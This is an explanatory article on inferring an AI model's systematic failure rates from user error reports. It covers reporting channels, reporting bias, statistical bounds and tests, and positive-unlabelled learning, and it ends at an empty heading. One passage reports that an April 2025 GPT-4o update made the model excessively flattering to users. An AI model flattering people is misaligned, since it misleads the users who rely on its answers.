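# Estimating a Model's Systematic Failure Rates from User-Reported Errors and Testing the Causes Users Suggest

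## What does a user's error report contain, and what does it leave out?

Users notice some of an AI system's mistakes, and some of those users report them. One user presses a thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer. Another types a complaint at an airport kiosk that the camera missed her glasses. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term *failure report* for written accounts like the kiosk complaint. In a slightly wider sense, a failure report is a user's account of one case in which the model went wrong, sometimes with a reason. A click alone also counts, but it gives the least detail.

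Developers want these reports because users run into situations that no test set covers. Complaints can also contain information that automated checks miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found that language models acting as judges often preferred the worse of two answers when the better one had been corrected using a user's feedback. But a company needs more than complaints to know how often its model fails, and on what.

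An invented example, adapted from a scenario that Cabrera and colleagues describe, makes the terms concrete. Travellers must take off their glasses for the photo at passport control, and a detector checks each photo for glasses. In one month the detector handles 100,000 photos of people wearing glasses, and in 20,000 of them the frames are clear. It sometimes misses the glasses. Travellers send in 200 reports, one per failed photo, and 120 of the 200 concern clear frames. (The figures are fictional, and the example leaves out photos of travellers without glasses, so the only possible mistake is a miss.)

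The *reference population* is every case the model handled in the period under study, reported or not. Here it is the 100,000 photos. A *slice* is a set of cases that share a property someone can describe, such as the 20,000 photos with clear frames. The *failure rate* is the share of all cases in a population, or in a slice of it, that the model gets wrong. For the clear-frame slice that means

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{clear-frame photos the detector got wrong}}{20{,}000}$$

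A *systematic failure* is a slice on which the model fails markedly more often than it does overall. Cabrera and colleagues note that the literature has no settled term for this, and other researchers write of "blind spots" or "unknown unknowns". A detector that missed every kind of glasses equally often would have no systematic failure in this sense, even if it made many errors.

### Why one report is rarely enough

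Software engineers have worked from users' bug reports for decades, so these reports look like an obvious template for reporting a model's errors. A good bug report describes the problem, lists the steps that reproduce it and attaches evidence such as a stack trace, a record of the functions the program was running when it broke. A single report may be enough for an engineer to repeat the crash and follow the trace to the faulty code.

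A trained model has no line of code that deals with clear frames, and the detector's wrong answers come from the same arithmetic as its right ones. An engineer can run the failed photo again and watch the detector miss the glasses, but this does not locate a fault. A single photo also doesn't show what kind of failure it is. The frames were clear, but perhaps the light was also poor and the traveller had turned her head, and any of these descriptions fits the one case. Cabrera and colleagues add that many failures are random and belong to no pattern. Developers therefore need many cases of the same problem before they can call it a systematic failure, and further evidence after that.

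Repeating a prompt may not reproduce a chatbot's error, because many language models choose their words partly at random. The model may also have changed in the meantime. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on systems for reporting AI flaws, points out that online services often hide the model's version from users, and that an issue may no longer be reproducible after the company makes a fix.

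### Reports of how a model failed, and reports of why

Some reports describe how the output was wrong, and others suggest why the model got it wrong. Cabrera and colleagues tried both kinds and concluded that the better choice depends on the task.

When a model's answer can be wrong in many ways, a developer first needs to know how it was wrong. For the image-captioning model that Cabrera and colleagues used, a useful report might explain that the dog is holding a frisbee, although the caption mentions a tennis ball. With enough reports like that, a developer can identify the errors the model makes repeatedly. This model described many standing dogs as holding a frisbee, whether or not there was one in the picture.

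In classification, by contrast, a report that only restates the error adds little. If a detector answers only "glasses" or "no glasses", the way it failed is already obvious. The user's idea of the reason may help, such as that the frames were thin or the person was looking to the side. One participant suggested two reasons for a missed pair, that the glasses were rimless and that they were reflective. The researchers also tried short tags instead of sentences, but these lost too much detail, particularly about actions and complicated image features.

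A developer can check a "how" report, which describes the output, by comparing the caption with the picture. A "why" report gives a *stated cause*, the user's reason for the error. This is a guess, made from one case, about the inner workings of a model the user cannot see, so the developer has to treat it as a hypothesis. Its quality also depends on how well the user understands the material. Cabrera and colleagues expect failure reports to work poorly for financial data or raw signals, where most people could not spot a mistake, though specialists such as radiologists might report usefully on a model that reads X-rays.

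### What the reporting channels record

Users usually report errors through a button. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features, most of them popular, and found a way to give feedback in 32. This was typically a thumbs-up or thumbs-down vote, often with a list of preset reasons or a free-text box. The products almost always invited negative feedback, but they invited positive feedback much less often or asked for less detail about it.

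What travels with the click varies from company to company:

- In Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, a thumbs vote stores the entire related conversation along with any custom style or preferences the user had set, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. It leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copied that content into the chat. If the model misread a connected file, then, the report may hold the wrong answer without the document behind it.
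- Gemini's "Bad response" button sends the prompts and responses, plus included files and personal content that Gemini got from connected apps. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* makes the reason optional.
- ChatGPT users who press thumbs-down can go on to select an issue from a list, as OpenAI explains. In OpenAI's separate Playground for developers the button is off by default. Once an organisation's owner enables it, users can share the conversation up to that point, with inputs, outputs and uploaded files (OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* sets out the terms).

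A report therefore usually includes the input and the output. None of the three companies lists the model version in these descriptions of what it collects, and the only settings they mention are Claude's styles and preferences. Staff can presumably look up the version and settings in their own logs, but an outside researcher who receives the same complaint doesn't have those logs.

It can also be unclear what a click refers to. Frik and colleagues tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, who disagreed about whether the thumbs rated the text just generated or the feature as a whole. Some of those with a harmful output or a technical fault to report looked for a menu or a support link instead of using the thumbs, so a team reading only the thumbs would see fewer of those failures. On OpenAI's forum, in a thread that begins *I’m confused about the thumbs up/down in regards to the following message*,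 a user asked whether thumbs-down under a flagged answer means that the answer was bad or that the content warning was mistaken. Someone replied that a separate moderation layer produces the warning. A count of thumbs-downs there would therefore combine the failures of two different systems.

Feedback commands tend to send more. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, typing /feedback sends the company the full conversation history, including code. The user can also open a public issue on GitHub, a site where developers share code and track bugs. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code's short satisfaction survey records only a rating unless the user agrees to a separate request to share the transcript. Support tickets usually contain more than a rating but less than a full transcript. Google's "Report a problem" form, which is similar to a support ticket, takes free text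 and an optional screenshot, so the user decides what evidence to supply. A forum post likewise contains only what its writer thought to include.

Public collections gather different cases. The AI Incident Database invites people to submit real-world incidents even when they doubt that an event qualifies, and its examples include a face recognition system that led to the arrest of an innocent person. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a repository of incidents reported in the news media, which cover false arrests but would probably not cover a month of missed spectacles.

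Flaw-reporting systems are meant to collect the technical details that the other channels lose. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 of these systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model, its version, the access route (the company's website, its programming interface or another firm's product) and the user's location. Of these details, most forms had a field only for the model's name, or left the rest to free text.

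*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, a system that lets a user prepare one report for many recipients. At its launch in July 2026, it was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations. The form has up to 30 fields, of which six are required. The required fields cover the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, its impact and the time. Steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence and the session identifier that would let a developer find the right log are all optional. The entry for prevalence holds the reporter's own estimate. A sample report in the paper lists it as "uncommon", with no count of attempts.

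None of these channels records how many times people used the system without trouble. If that count exists, it is in the company's usage logs, and even the company may have difficulty linking it to the complaints. Anthropic, for example, does not combine a user's feedback with that user's other conversations.

### Two gaps

The 200 reports about the invented detector contain no correct cases, because only a failed photo prompts a report. The developer knows that the detector missed at least 120 pairs of clear frames, but the reports give no information about the other 19,880 clear-frame photos. The detector may have handled nearly all of them properly, or it may have missed thousands more that went unreported, since a traveller whose glasses escape detection gets an accepted photo and has little reason to complain. Cabrera and colleagues likewise note that, despite all the mentions of clear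 glasses in their own eyeglass reports, the model might classify clear glasses correctly about as often as dark-rimmed ones.

Chatbot feedback has a milder form of the same problem, because some users do send praise. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) reports that few users respond, and that they do so far more often when something has broken. It cites a deployed system whose quality was estimated at 34% from user feedback and 83% after correction.

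The other gap is that a stated cause may only accompany the real one. Suppose the travellers blame their clear frames, but people in clear frames also tend to wear them low on the nose. The low position could be what defeats the detector, and clear frames would still appear in many reports. Statisticians call a hidden factor like this a *confounder*. Cabrera and colleagues use this possibility to explain why users' reasons need testing. A developer who believed the reports might gather thousands of new training photos of clear frames, all worn at eye level, and find that the detector still missed the same people.

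Filling one of these gaps does not fill the other. With a complete count of the detector's misses, the developer would know the exact failure rate for clear frames but still could not tell whether the frames or their position on the face caused the misses. The developer also would not know how many of the 20,000 the detector got wrong, even with proof that clear frames caused it to fail in a particular photo.

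## What can be inferred from the reports alone?

In the invented passport example, clear frames appear in 20% of the photos but in 60% of the reports. The company could receive these 200 reports because the detector has trouble with clear frames, or because it handles all frames equally well and people in clear frames complain more readily.

### Two explanations for the same reports

Suppose the detector misses 3% of clear frames and 0.5% of other frames, and travellers report 20% of misses whatever they are wearing (the *unequal-failure* scenario). Or suppose it misses 1% of both, but travellers report 60% of misses involving clear frames and only 10% of the others, perhaps because a forum for wearers of clear frames has shared a link to the complaint form (the *unequal-reporting* scenario). The *reporting probability* is the chance that a user reports a failure once it has happened.

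| Invented scenario | Frames | Photos | Failure rate | Failures | Reporting probability | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal failure | Clear | 20,000 | 3% | 600 | 20% | 120 |
| Unequal failure | Other | 80,000 | 0.5% | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| Unequal reporting | Clear | 20,000 | 1% | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Unequal reporting | Other | 80,000 | 1% | 800 | 10% | 80 |

Bayes' rule gives the share of reports that concern clear frames. Write $f$ for a slice's failure rate and $q$ for its reporting probability, with the subscript $c$ for clear frames and $o$ for other frames:

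$$P(\text{clear}\mid\text{report})=\frac{P(\text{clear})\,f_c\,q_c}{P(\text{clear})\,f_c\,q_c+P(\text{other})\,f_o\,q_o}$$

With unequal failure this comes to

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.03\times 0.2}{0.2\times 0.03\times 0.2+0.8\times 0.005\times 0.2}=\frac{0.0012}{0.0020}=60\%$$

and with unequal reporting to

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.01\times 0.6}{0.2\times 0.01\times 0.6+0.8\times 0.01\times 0.1}=\frac{0.0012}{0.0020}=60\%$$

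For each slice, the reports can only be used to estimate the product of the failure rate and the reporting probability. This product is about 0.6% for clear frames (120 of 20,000) and 0.1% for other frames (80 of 80,000), and any pair of factors with the right product fits the reports equally well. More reports would make the estimate of each product more precise but leave the factors as uncertain as before.

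The overall failure rate has the same problem. If every report is genuine, the detector failed at least 200 times, or on 0.2% of the photos. But it could also have missed all 100,000 pairs of glasses, with only one traveller in 500 complaining. The overall failure rate could therefore be anywhere between 0.2% and 100%.

Comparisons between slices are hardly more reliable. The *relative risk* of clear frames compared with all photos is the clear-frame failure rate divided by the overall failure rate. It would be almost 5 if the detector missed every clear pair and only the 80 reported pairs of other frames. It would be below 0.01 if the detector missed only the 120 reported clear pairs and every pair of other frames. Both extremes are implausible given what people already know about detectors and travellers, but the reports alone don't rule them out. To narrow the range, a developer needs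 an assumption about the reporting probability or other evidence, such as a random sample of photos that staff check by hand.

### What makes people report a failure

A user has to notice a failure before reporting it, and some failures are much easier to notice than others. Measuring the effect is hard for the reason just given, but Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to do it for the problems that residents report to city services. Several people may report the same damaged tree. The first report establishes that the problem exists, and the pace of the later ones indicates how readily people report problems of that type. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate $\lambda$, the estimate is

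$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\sum_i M_i}{\sum_i (e_i-s_i)}$$

where $M_i$ is the number of repeat reports about problem $i$ after its first report at time $s_i$, and $e_i$ is the time when the city acts on the problem or a fixed waiting period runs out. Liu and colleagues also prove that without the repeat reports, nobody could separate how often problems occur from how often residents report them.

They applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York street trees, made between mid-2017 and mid-2020. For an average-sized tree in Manhattan, they estimated that a hazard went unreported for 2.2 days, and a problem with roots, sewers or pavements for 111 days. In Queens both delays were about twice as long. Inspectors said that residents have trouble spotting root problems, which are often underground. Even for comparable incidents, reporting rates rose with a neighbourhood's population density,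 income and level of education. Counting reported incidents per tree would not have revealed this, because the number was, if anything, slightly lower in the neighbourhoods that reported fastest.

An AI developer could use the same method only where several people can see the same failure independently, such as a wrong summary that a search engine shows to everyone who types a certain question. Liu and colleagues warn that their method does not easily handle private incidents like bed bugs in an apartment. A missed pair of glasses is similarly private, because usually only one person sees the error.

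Severity also affects whether people report a problem. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) accepts reports from anyone about health problems after vaccination. The official guide to interpreting VAERS data says that the system receives reports of only a small fraction of adverse events, and that people probably report serious and unexpected events more often than minor ones like a sore arm.

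Hazell and Shakir's review of the under-reporting of drug reactions, which *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises, collected 43 estimates from 37 studies in 12 countries. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%. The gravest reactions may also go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. At one Australian centre, by contrast, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file.

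Because reporting probabilities vary this widely, borrowing one from another field is little better than guessing. The 200 passport reports would represent about 1,100 failures if travellers reported 18% of them, but 10,000 if they reported 2%.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that people may also not report errors because reporting takes too much effort or because they don't know they can. A shorter reporting form could therefore double the number of complaints even if the model has not changed.

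Publicity also changes the number of reports. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users found that it had become excessively flattering. They posted so many examples that the company withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that this failure was well suited to social media because it seemed to affect everyone and the examples were often funny or inflammatory. They contrast it with Reddit threads from about the same time that described severe mental health crises among ChatGPT users but led to no comparable public response. A serious flaw that affects few people may never produce a popular post.

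Publicity also brings in mistaken reports. In *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, the CDC, which helps run the database, cautions that people who hear about side effects may report any health problem that follows a vaccination. For this and other reasons, it adds, VAERS data usually cannot show how often an event occurs in a population.

Polls that anyone can join have a similar self-selection problem. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reported on a poll that the technology site Android Authority published on 3 November 2026. The site asked readers whether Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. Of more than 1,200 votes, over 60% were for "worse", just under 20% were for "no", and 14.6% were from readers who were not sure. Excluding the 5.6% of voters who did not use Gemini, just under 65% voted "worse".

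The site ran the poll after Reddit threads had called Gemini "dumber", so readers with that complaint had more reason to vote, though nobody knows how much more. If they were four times as likely to vote as the site's other Gemini users, only about 32% of its Gemini users thought it had got worse. More votes would not remove this uncertainty. The published answers also add up to about 100%, which leaves no room for a separate option for people who thought Gemini had improved. Each vote records an impression formed over months, so there is no specific failure to examine.

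### From overrepresentation to relative risk

Reporting probabilities vary, sometimes severalfold, but reports can still be used to compare groups if one assumes a limit on how much those probabilities vary. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out what follows from such a limit. They had in mind groups of people facing discrimination or medical side effects, but the argument applies equally to slices of photos.

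The first assumption is that each group $G$'s share of all cases in the reference population, $\mu_G^0$, is known. For most vaccines that figure is missing because, as CDC notes, the number of people vaccinated is usually unavailable, though COVID-19 is an exception. A company with usage logs knows the total number of cases, but it still has to find out how many of its 100,000 photos show clear frames.

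The group's share of the reports is $\mu_G$. Dividing it by the group's share of the population, $\mu_G^0$, gives the group's *overrepresentation*, which for clear frames is 60% / 20% = 3. An error in the population share makes the overrepresentation wrong by the same factor. If 40,000 of the photos had shown clear frames, the same reports would give only 1.5.

Next comes the *report-to-incidence ratio*, the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events. With $R$ for a report and $Y$ for a harmful event (here a failure), the ratio for the whole population and for the group is

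$$\rho=\frac{P(R)}{P(Y)},\qquad \rho_G=\frac{P(R\mid G)}{P(Y\mid G)}$$

This ratio differs slightly from the reporting probability because $R$ includes mistaken reports. In the passport example, every report is genuine, so the two are equal. The crucial assumption is that the group's ratio is at most $b$ times the population's, or $\rho_G\le b\,\rho$.

The relative risk of the group compared with the whole population is $P(Y\mid G)/P(Y)$. Rewriting both failure rates with the definitions above gives

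$$\frac{P(Y\mid G)}{P(Y)}=\frac{P(R\mid G)}{P(R)}\cdot\frac{\rho}{\rho_G}$$

By Bayes' rule, $P(R\mid G)/P(R)$ equals $P(G\mid R)/P(G)$, which is the overrepresentation $\mu_G/\mu_G^0$. The other factor, $\rho/\rho_G$, is at least $1/b$. Hence

$$\text{relative risk}\;\ge\;\frac{\text{overrepresentation}}{b}$$

In the unequal-failure scenario, travellers report 20% of failures in both slices, so $b$ is 1 and clear frames fail at least three times as often as the average photo. This bound is correct, since the true failure rates are 3% for clear frames and 1% for the average photo. In the unequal-reporting scenario, travellers report 60% of clear-frame failures but 20% of failures overall (200 of 1,000), so $b$ is 3. The bound is then 3 / 3 = 1, which is also correct, since clear frames fail exactly as often as the average photo.

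A developer cannot tell what $b$ is from the reports, but can use the bound to ask whether people in clear frames could plausibly report failures at three times the average rate. If the developer believes that 1.5 times is the most anyone could defend, clear frames must fail at least twice as often as the average photo. It is easy to set the limit on $b$ too high, because the average includes the clear-frame group itself. In this example, a $b$ of 3 means that travellers report clear-frame failures six times as readily as other failures.

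Dai and colleagues also derive the group's failure rate itself, which they call the incidence rate. Let $r$ be the share of the entire population that files a report. Let $\gamma^{TR}_G$ be the rate at which group members report failures that did happen to them, divided by $r$, and let $\gamma^{FR}_G$ be the rate at which members who had no failure report one anyway, also divided by $r$. The group's overrepresentation then has two parts, from true and false reports:

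$$\frac{\mu_G}{\mu_G^0}=\gamma^{TR}_G\,IR_G+\gamma^{FR}_G\,(1-IR_G)$$

Solving for the incidence rate gives

$$IR_G=\frac{\mu_G/\mu_G^0-\gamma^{FR}_G}{\gamma^{TR}_G-\gamma^{FR}_G}$$

as long as true reports are more common than false ones, relative to the number of people who could make them. In the passport example $r$ is 0.2% and nobody reports a correct photo. With unequal failure, $\gamma^{TR}$ for clear frames is 20% / 0.2% = 100, so their failure rate is 3 / 100 = 3%. With unequal reporting it is 60% / 0.2% = 300, and the failure rate is 1%.

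The formula can produce alarming estimates. In an example from the paper, a group has an overrepresentation of at least 1.5, a $\gamma^{TR}$ of 2 and a $\gamma^{FR}$ of 1, which implies that at least half the group was harmed. The researchers describe these assumptions as generous, but the estimate depends heavily on them. They imply that people who were harmed are only twice as likely to file a report as people in the same group who were not. Where almost every report is genuine and failures are rare, the same overrepresentation would correspond to a far lower failure rate.

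### Testing the reports as they arrive

A group may also look overrepresented by chance, especially when there are few reports. Dai and colleagues therefore test, after each new report, whether a group's true share of the reports exceeds $\beta$ times its share of the population. Their two kinds of test both limit the chance of ever flagging a group wrongly, however often the developer checks, and adjust for the number of groups tested.

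The sequential z-test counts the reports from each group. It flags a group when, after $t$ reports, the count passes

$$t\,\beta\mu_G^0+C\sqrt{2.07\,t\,\ln\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal G|\,(2+\log_2 t)^2}{\alpha}\right)}$$

Here $|\mathcal G|$ is the number of groups and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of any false flag. The first term is the expected count at exactly $\beta$-fold overrepresentation, and the second is a margin for chance. Setting $C$ to ½ guarantees the error limit for any number of reports. A smaller $C$, calculated from the group's population share, gives faster results, but the guarantee then holds only as the number of reports grows very large. In the passport example, with two groups, a $\beta$ of 2, an $\alpha$ of 10% and $C$ at ½, the threshold after 200 reports is about 108, so the 120 reports about clear frames pass it.

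The betting-style test works like a gambler who bets against the claim that the group is not overrepresented by more than $\beta$. The stake starts at 1, and each report multiplies it by

$$1+\lambda\,(\mathbf 1[\text{report is from }G]-\beta\mu_G^0)$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. In the full method $\lambda$ adapts to the earlier reports. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 2, every report about clear frames multiplies the stake by 1.3, and every other report multiplies it by 0.8. If clear frames made up exactly 40% of reports in the long run, the bet would be fair and the gambler would have no reason to expect a profit. A large profit is therefore evidence of a higher share. The test flags the group when the stake reaches $|\mathcal G|/\alpha$, which is 20 here. After all 200 reports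 it would stand at more than 800,000.

Both tests would flag clear frames in the unequal-reporting scenario as well. The flag would be correct, since clear frames are overrepresented in the reports, but a developer would be wrong to infer a higher failure rate from it.

Dai and colleagues ran the tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, taking the reports in their actual order. They compared 29 groups defined by age and sex, with an error limit of 10%. With the threshold set at twofold overrepresentation, the betting-style test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and males aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The z-test with the full guarantee flagged the same two groups after 69 and 530 reports, and the faster version flagged them after 34 and 256. Later studies confirmed that young men were the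 group most affected.

That is impressively quick, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis because case studies had drawn attention to it in early 2021. The vaccination data listed age and sex separately, so they estimated the share in each combined group by multiplying the two shares, which assumes that age and sex were unrelated among vaccinated people. They set $\beta$ to 2, assuming that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the population's average reporting rate. Under the incidence formula, a flag at that threshold establishes only that the group's true rate is above zero.

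The other trial used mortgage applications, where the researchers could check the flags against the truth. They took 2019 data from three large US lenders and counted as harm any refusal of an applicant with a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No reports existed, so they simulated them for about 183,000 refused applicants, in 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. In one simulation, the chance of reporting a refusal fell from 90% for applicants with healthy ratios to 10% for those in the worst category. In another, everyone reported. The least favourable simulation reversed the first pattern, so most reports came from people whose refusal did not count as harm.

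The table gives results for the betting-style test, averaged over 100 random orderings of the reports. Relative risk compares the first flagged group with all applicants, and the second column gives the $b$ needed to cover every group.

| Who reported | Largest $b$ | Reports to first flag, $\beta$ = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports to first flag, $\beta$ = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
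| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 (99 of 100 runs) | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

On average, the betting-style test picked out groups that did fare worse, even when most reports were misleading. The faster z-test was less reliable. With a $\beta$ of 1.6 and the least favourable reporting pattern, it raised its first flag after 271 reports on average, and the flagged groups had an average relative risk of 1.05, barely above that of applicants in general. The bound allowed for this result. An overrepresentation of 1.6 divided by a $b$ of 2.7 is about 0.6, and a bound below 1 does not guarantee any extra risk. But a lender's customers would not know their own $b$, which the researchers could calculate only because they had invented the reporting behaviour.

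The tests also treat each report as an independent draw from a stable source. But a news story can bring in a hundred complaints from one group overnight, and one angry traveller can prompt others to complain. Dai and colleagues say their framework can accommodate weaker assumptions than independence, but the developer must still choose a model of how reports arrive. Follow-up reports can also distort the count. According to CDC, the public VAERS files have included follow-up reports about the same patient, vaccine and dose since May 2025. Counting each one as a new event would give extra weight to the cases that attract follow-up.

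### Comparing kinds of failure within the reports

Drug-safety researchers often have no count of the people who took a drug. They can still compare what people report about one drug with what people report about others. The usual measure, the *proportional reporting ratio*, starts from four counts:

| | Reports of the failure of interest | Reports of other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the property | $a$ | $b'$ |
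| Cases without it | $c$ | $d$ |

$$PRR=\frac{a/(a+b')}{c/(c+d)}$$

For a drug, the property is having taken it, and the "failure" is a particular side effect. *Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (González Mariño, 2026) applied the ratio to VAERS reports about people aged 6 to 29. Of 14,367 adverse events reported for the vaccine, 11 (about 0.08%) were serious cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. The study compared this share with the share for all other vaccines. It counted the result as a signal only if the ratio was at least 2, there were at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts depart from those expected by chance) was at least 4.

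Unlike a simple count, the ratio removes any difference in reporting that applies equally to all kinds of failure. If people who took one drug are five times as likely to report every side effect, both $a$ and $b'$ grow fivefold and their proportion stays the same.

Unfortunately, this method also removes a difference in failure rates when a property raises every kind of failure equally. Suppose staff at the invented passport office sort the 200 misses by how sure the detector was that it saw no glasses. They find 90 confident misses and 30 borderline ones for clear frames, and 60 and 20 for other frames. Confident misses make up 75% of both groups, so the ratio is 1. The ratio would be 1 in both the unequal-failure and unequal-reporting scenarios. In the first, clear frames cause six times as many failures of both kinds per photo as other frames do, while in the second they make no difference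 to failures.

The proportional reporting ratio also doesn't correct for publicity about one particular combination. After news stories about a vaccine and a heart problem, people may report the two together more often than the overall reporting rate of each would predict. Using several measures does not solve this. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* examined 9,755,435 VAERS reports with the proportional reporting ratio and three related measures, and kept the 26 vaccines that passed all four. Requiring agreement should remove some chance findings, but it doesn't remove the reporting bias, because all four measures are calculated from the same table for each vaccine.

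*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) examined clinicians' comments on AI software that writes up medical appointments. Wrong medication names, doses or instructions accounted for 18.5% of the safety-related feedback. This is good evidence that the problem exists and a reasonable guide to what to investigate. It does not mean that the software gets medication wrong in 18.5% of notes, or even that medication errors are its most common safety problem, since clinicians may notice a wrong dose more readily than a missing detail. The clinicians had also opted in to the software, so those who distrusted it may never have used it.

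### Learning from reported and unreported cases

A developer with logs also has the inputs of unreported cases. Machine-learning researchers have studied this kind of data for years under the name *positive-unlabelled learning*. Reported failures are the known positives, and all other cases are unlabelled because each might be a success or an unreported failure.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that under one assumption the problem becomes surprisingly simple. Let $x$ be the features of a case, $y=1$ a failure and $s=1$ a report. They assume that every failure has the same chance $c$ of being reported, whatever its features:

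$$P(s=1\mid x,\,y=1)=P(s=1\mid y=1)=c$$

They call this "selected completely at random". Since only failures attract reports, the chance of a report is the chance of a failure times $c$, and so

$$P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{P(s=1\mid x)}{c}$$

The developer can train an ordinary classifier to predict which cases users will report, then divide its output by $c$. Even if $c$ is unknown, the classifier ranks cases correctly from least to most likely to fail.

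In the passport example, travellers report failures for 0.6% of clear-frame photos and 0.1% of the others. Dividing by a $c$ of 20% gives failure rates of 3% and 0.5%, which is correct in the case of unequal failure. In the case of unequal reporting, both groups fail 1% of the time, but travellers still report 20% of failures overall, so the method gives the same 3% and 0.5%. It therefore wrongly ranks clear frames as more likely to fail.

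And where would $c$ come from? Elkan and Noto estimate it by averaging the classifier's predicted chance of a report over cases that do have reports. In a simulation with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, they labelled 20% of the positives and recovered a $c$ of 0.1928. But their derivation requires reported cases whose features make failure certain. With frame type as the only feature, no passport photo is like that. The estimate would be

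$$\frac{120\times 0.006+80\times 0.001}{200}=0.004$$

which implies a failure rate of 150% for clear frames. A classifier that uses the whole photo might do better, if there are photos that the detector is bound to miss.

In their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) explain why some requirement like this is unavoidable. When few cases have labels, the data alone cannot show whether positives are rare or are just rarely labelled. Researchers therefore add assumptions, such as that an "anchor set" exists, a describable subset in which every case is positive. For example, if the detector were known to miss every pair of mirrored glasses, the share of those photos with reports would give the reporting probability for mirrored glasses. The developer would have to assume that travellers wearing clear frames are equally likely to report an error before using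 that figure for them.

Later work lets the reporting probability vary from case to case. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) replaces the constant $c$ with a *propensity score*, the chance that a positive case with given features receives a label. It estimates these scores from the data, and its classifiers outperformed ones that assumed a constant when the labelling probability varied. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, estimate the propensity and the chance of being positive together. Their method matched or outperformed leading alternatives on 20 datasets under various labelling patterns. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* tries to avoid estimating individual propensities by making a different assumption about how positives get labelled.

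These methods suit failure reports better than a constant $c$ does, because reporting depends on the case. But a good classification score on a benchmark does not show that the estimated propensities are right for a new set of complaints. For clear frames, a propensity of 20% with a 3% failure rate fits the reports exactly as well as a propensity of 60% with a 1% failure rate. Bekker and Davis note that learning from such data requires further assumptions when the labelling mechanism is unknown. To avoid these assumptions, a developer has to check some of the photos that nobody complained about.

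## How are users' descriptions turned into a pattern that can be tested?

Staff need to know what to look for before they can check the photos that nobody complained about. In the invented passport example, travellers describe the same problem in different words, such as "my glasses have clear frames", "see-through rims" and "you can hardly see them". Developers can group such descriptions through *error analysis*. They read a sample of failures, label what went wrong in each, merge similar labels into categories, count the cases in each category, and write a rule for which cases belong in it.

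### From descriptions to categories

Many user submissions do not describe a failure and have to be removed first. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) began with 5,302 issues from the GitHub pages of open-source language models. The researchers searched these for words related to failure, then removed feature requests and general questions, such as how to verify a download.

*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) sampled 200 random issues each for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Three of the researchers sorted the 600 issues without a fixed list of categories, and labelled the symptom separately from the root cause. The same separation would help with the passport photos, because a reader who starts from the words "clear frames" may never notice a bright window in the background. One column can hold what a reader sees in the photo (clear frames, worn low, a bright window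 behind) and another the traveller's stated cause.

Merging the labels takes judgement. "Transparent" and "see-through" can go together, but rimless glasses might need their own category because they have no visible rim. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of models that read text from images, GPT-5.2 labelled 1,000 randomly chosen errors. A person approved or rejected every new label and merger, and an expert then grouped the labels into broader categories.

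One failure often fits several categories, which complicates counting. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had a language model inspect wrong answers that twelve models, including itself, gave to maths problems. It found evidence of more than one kind of error in half of the 1,546 failures, but the sorting software kept only the first kind it tested for. Depending on the order of the tests, one kind, in which a model identifies a detail and then drops or misuses it, made up from 26.4% to 76.4% of failures. Allowing several labels per case avoids this problem, so a passport photo can count under both "clear frames" and "poor light", although the shares will then add up to more than 100%.

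### A rule for membership

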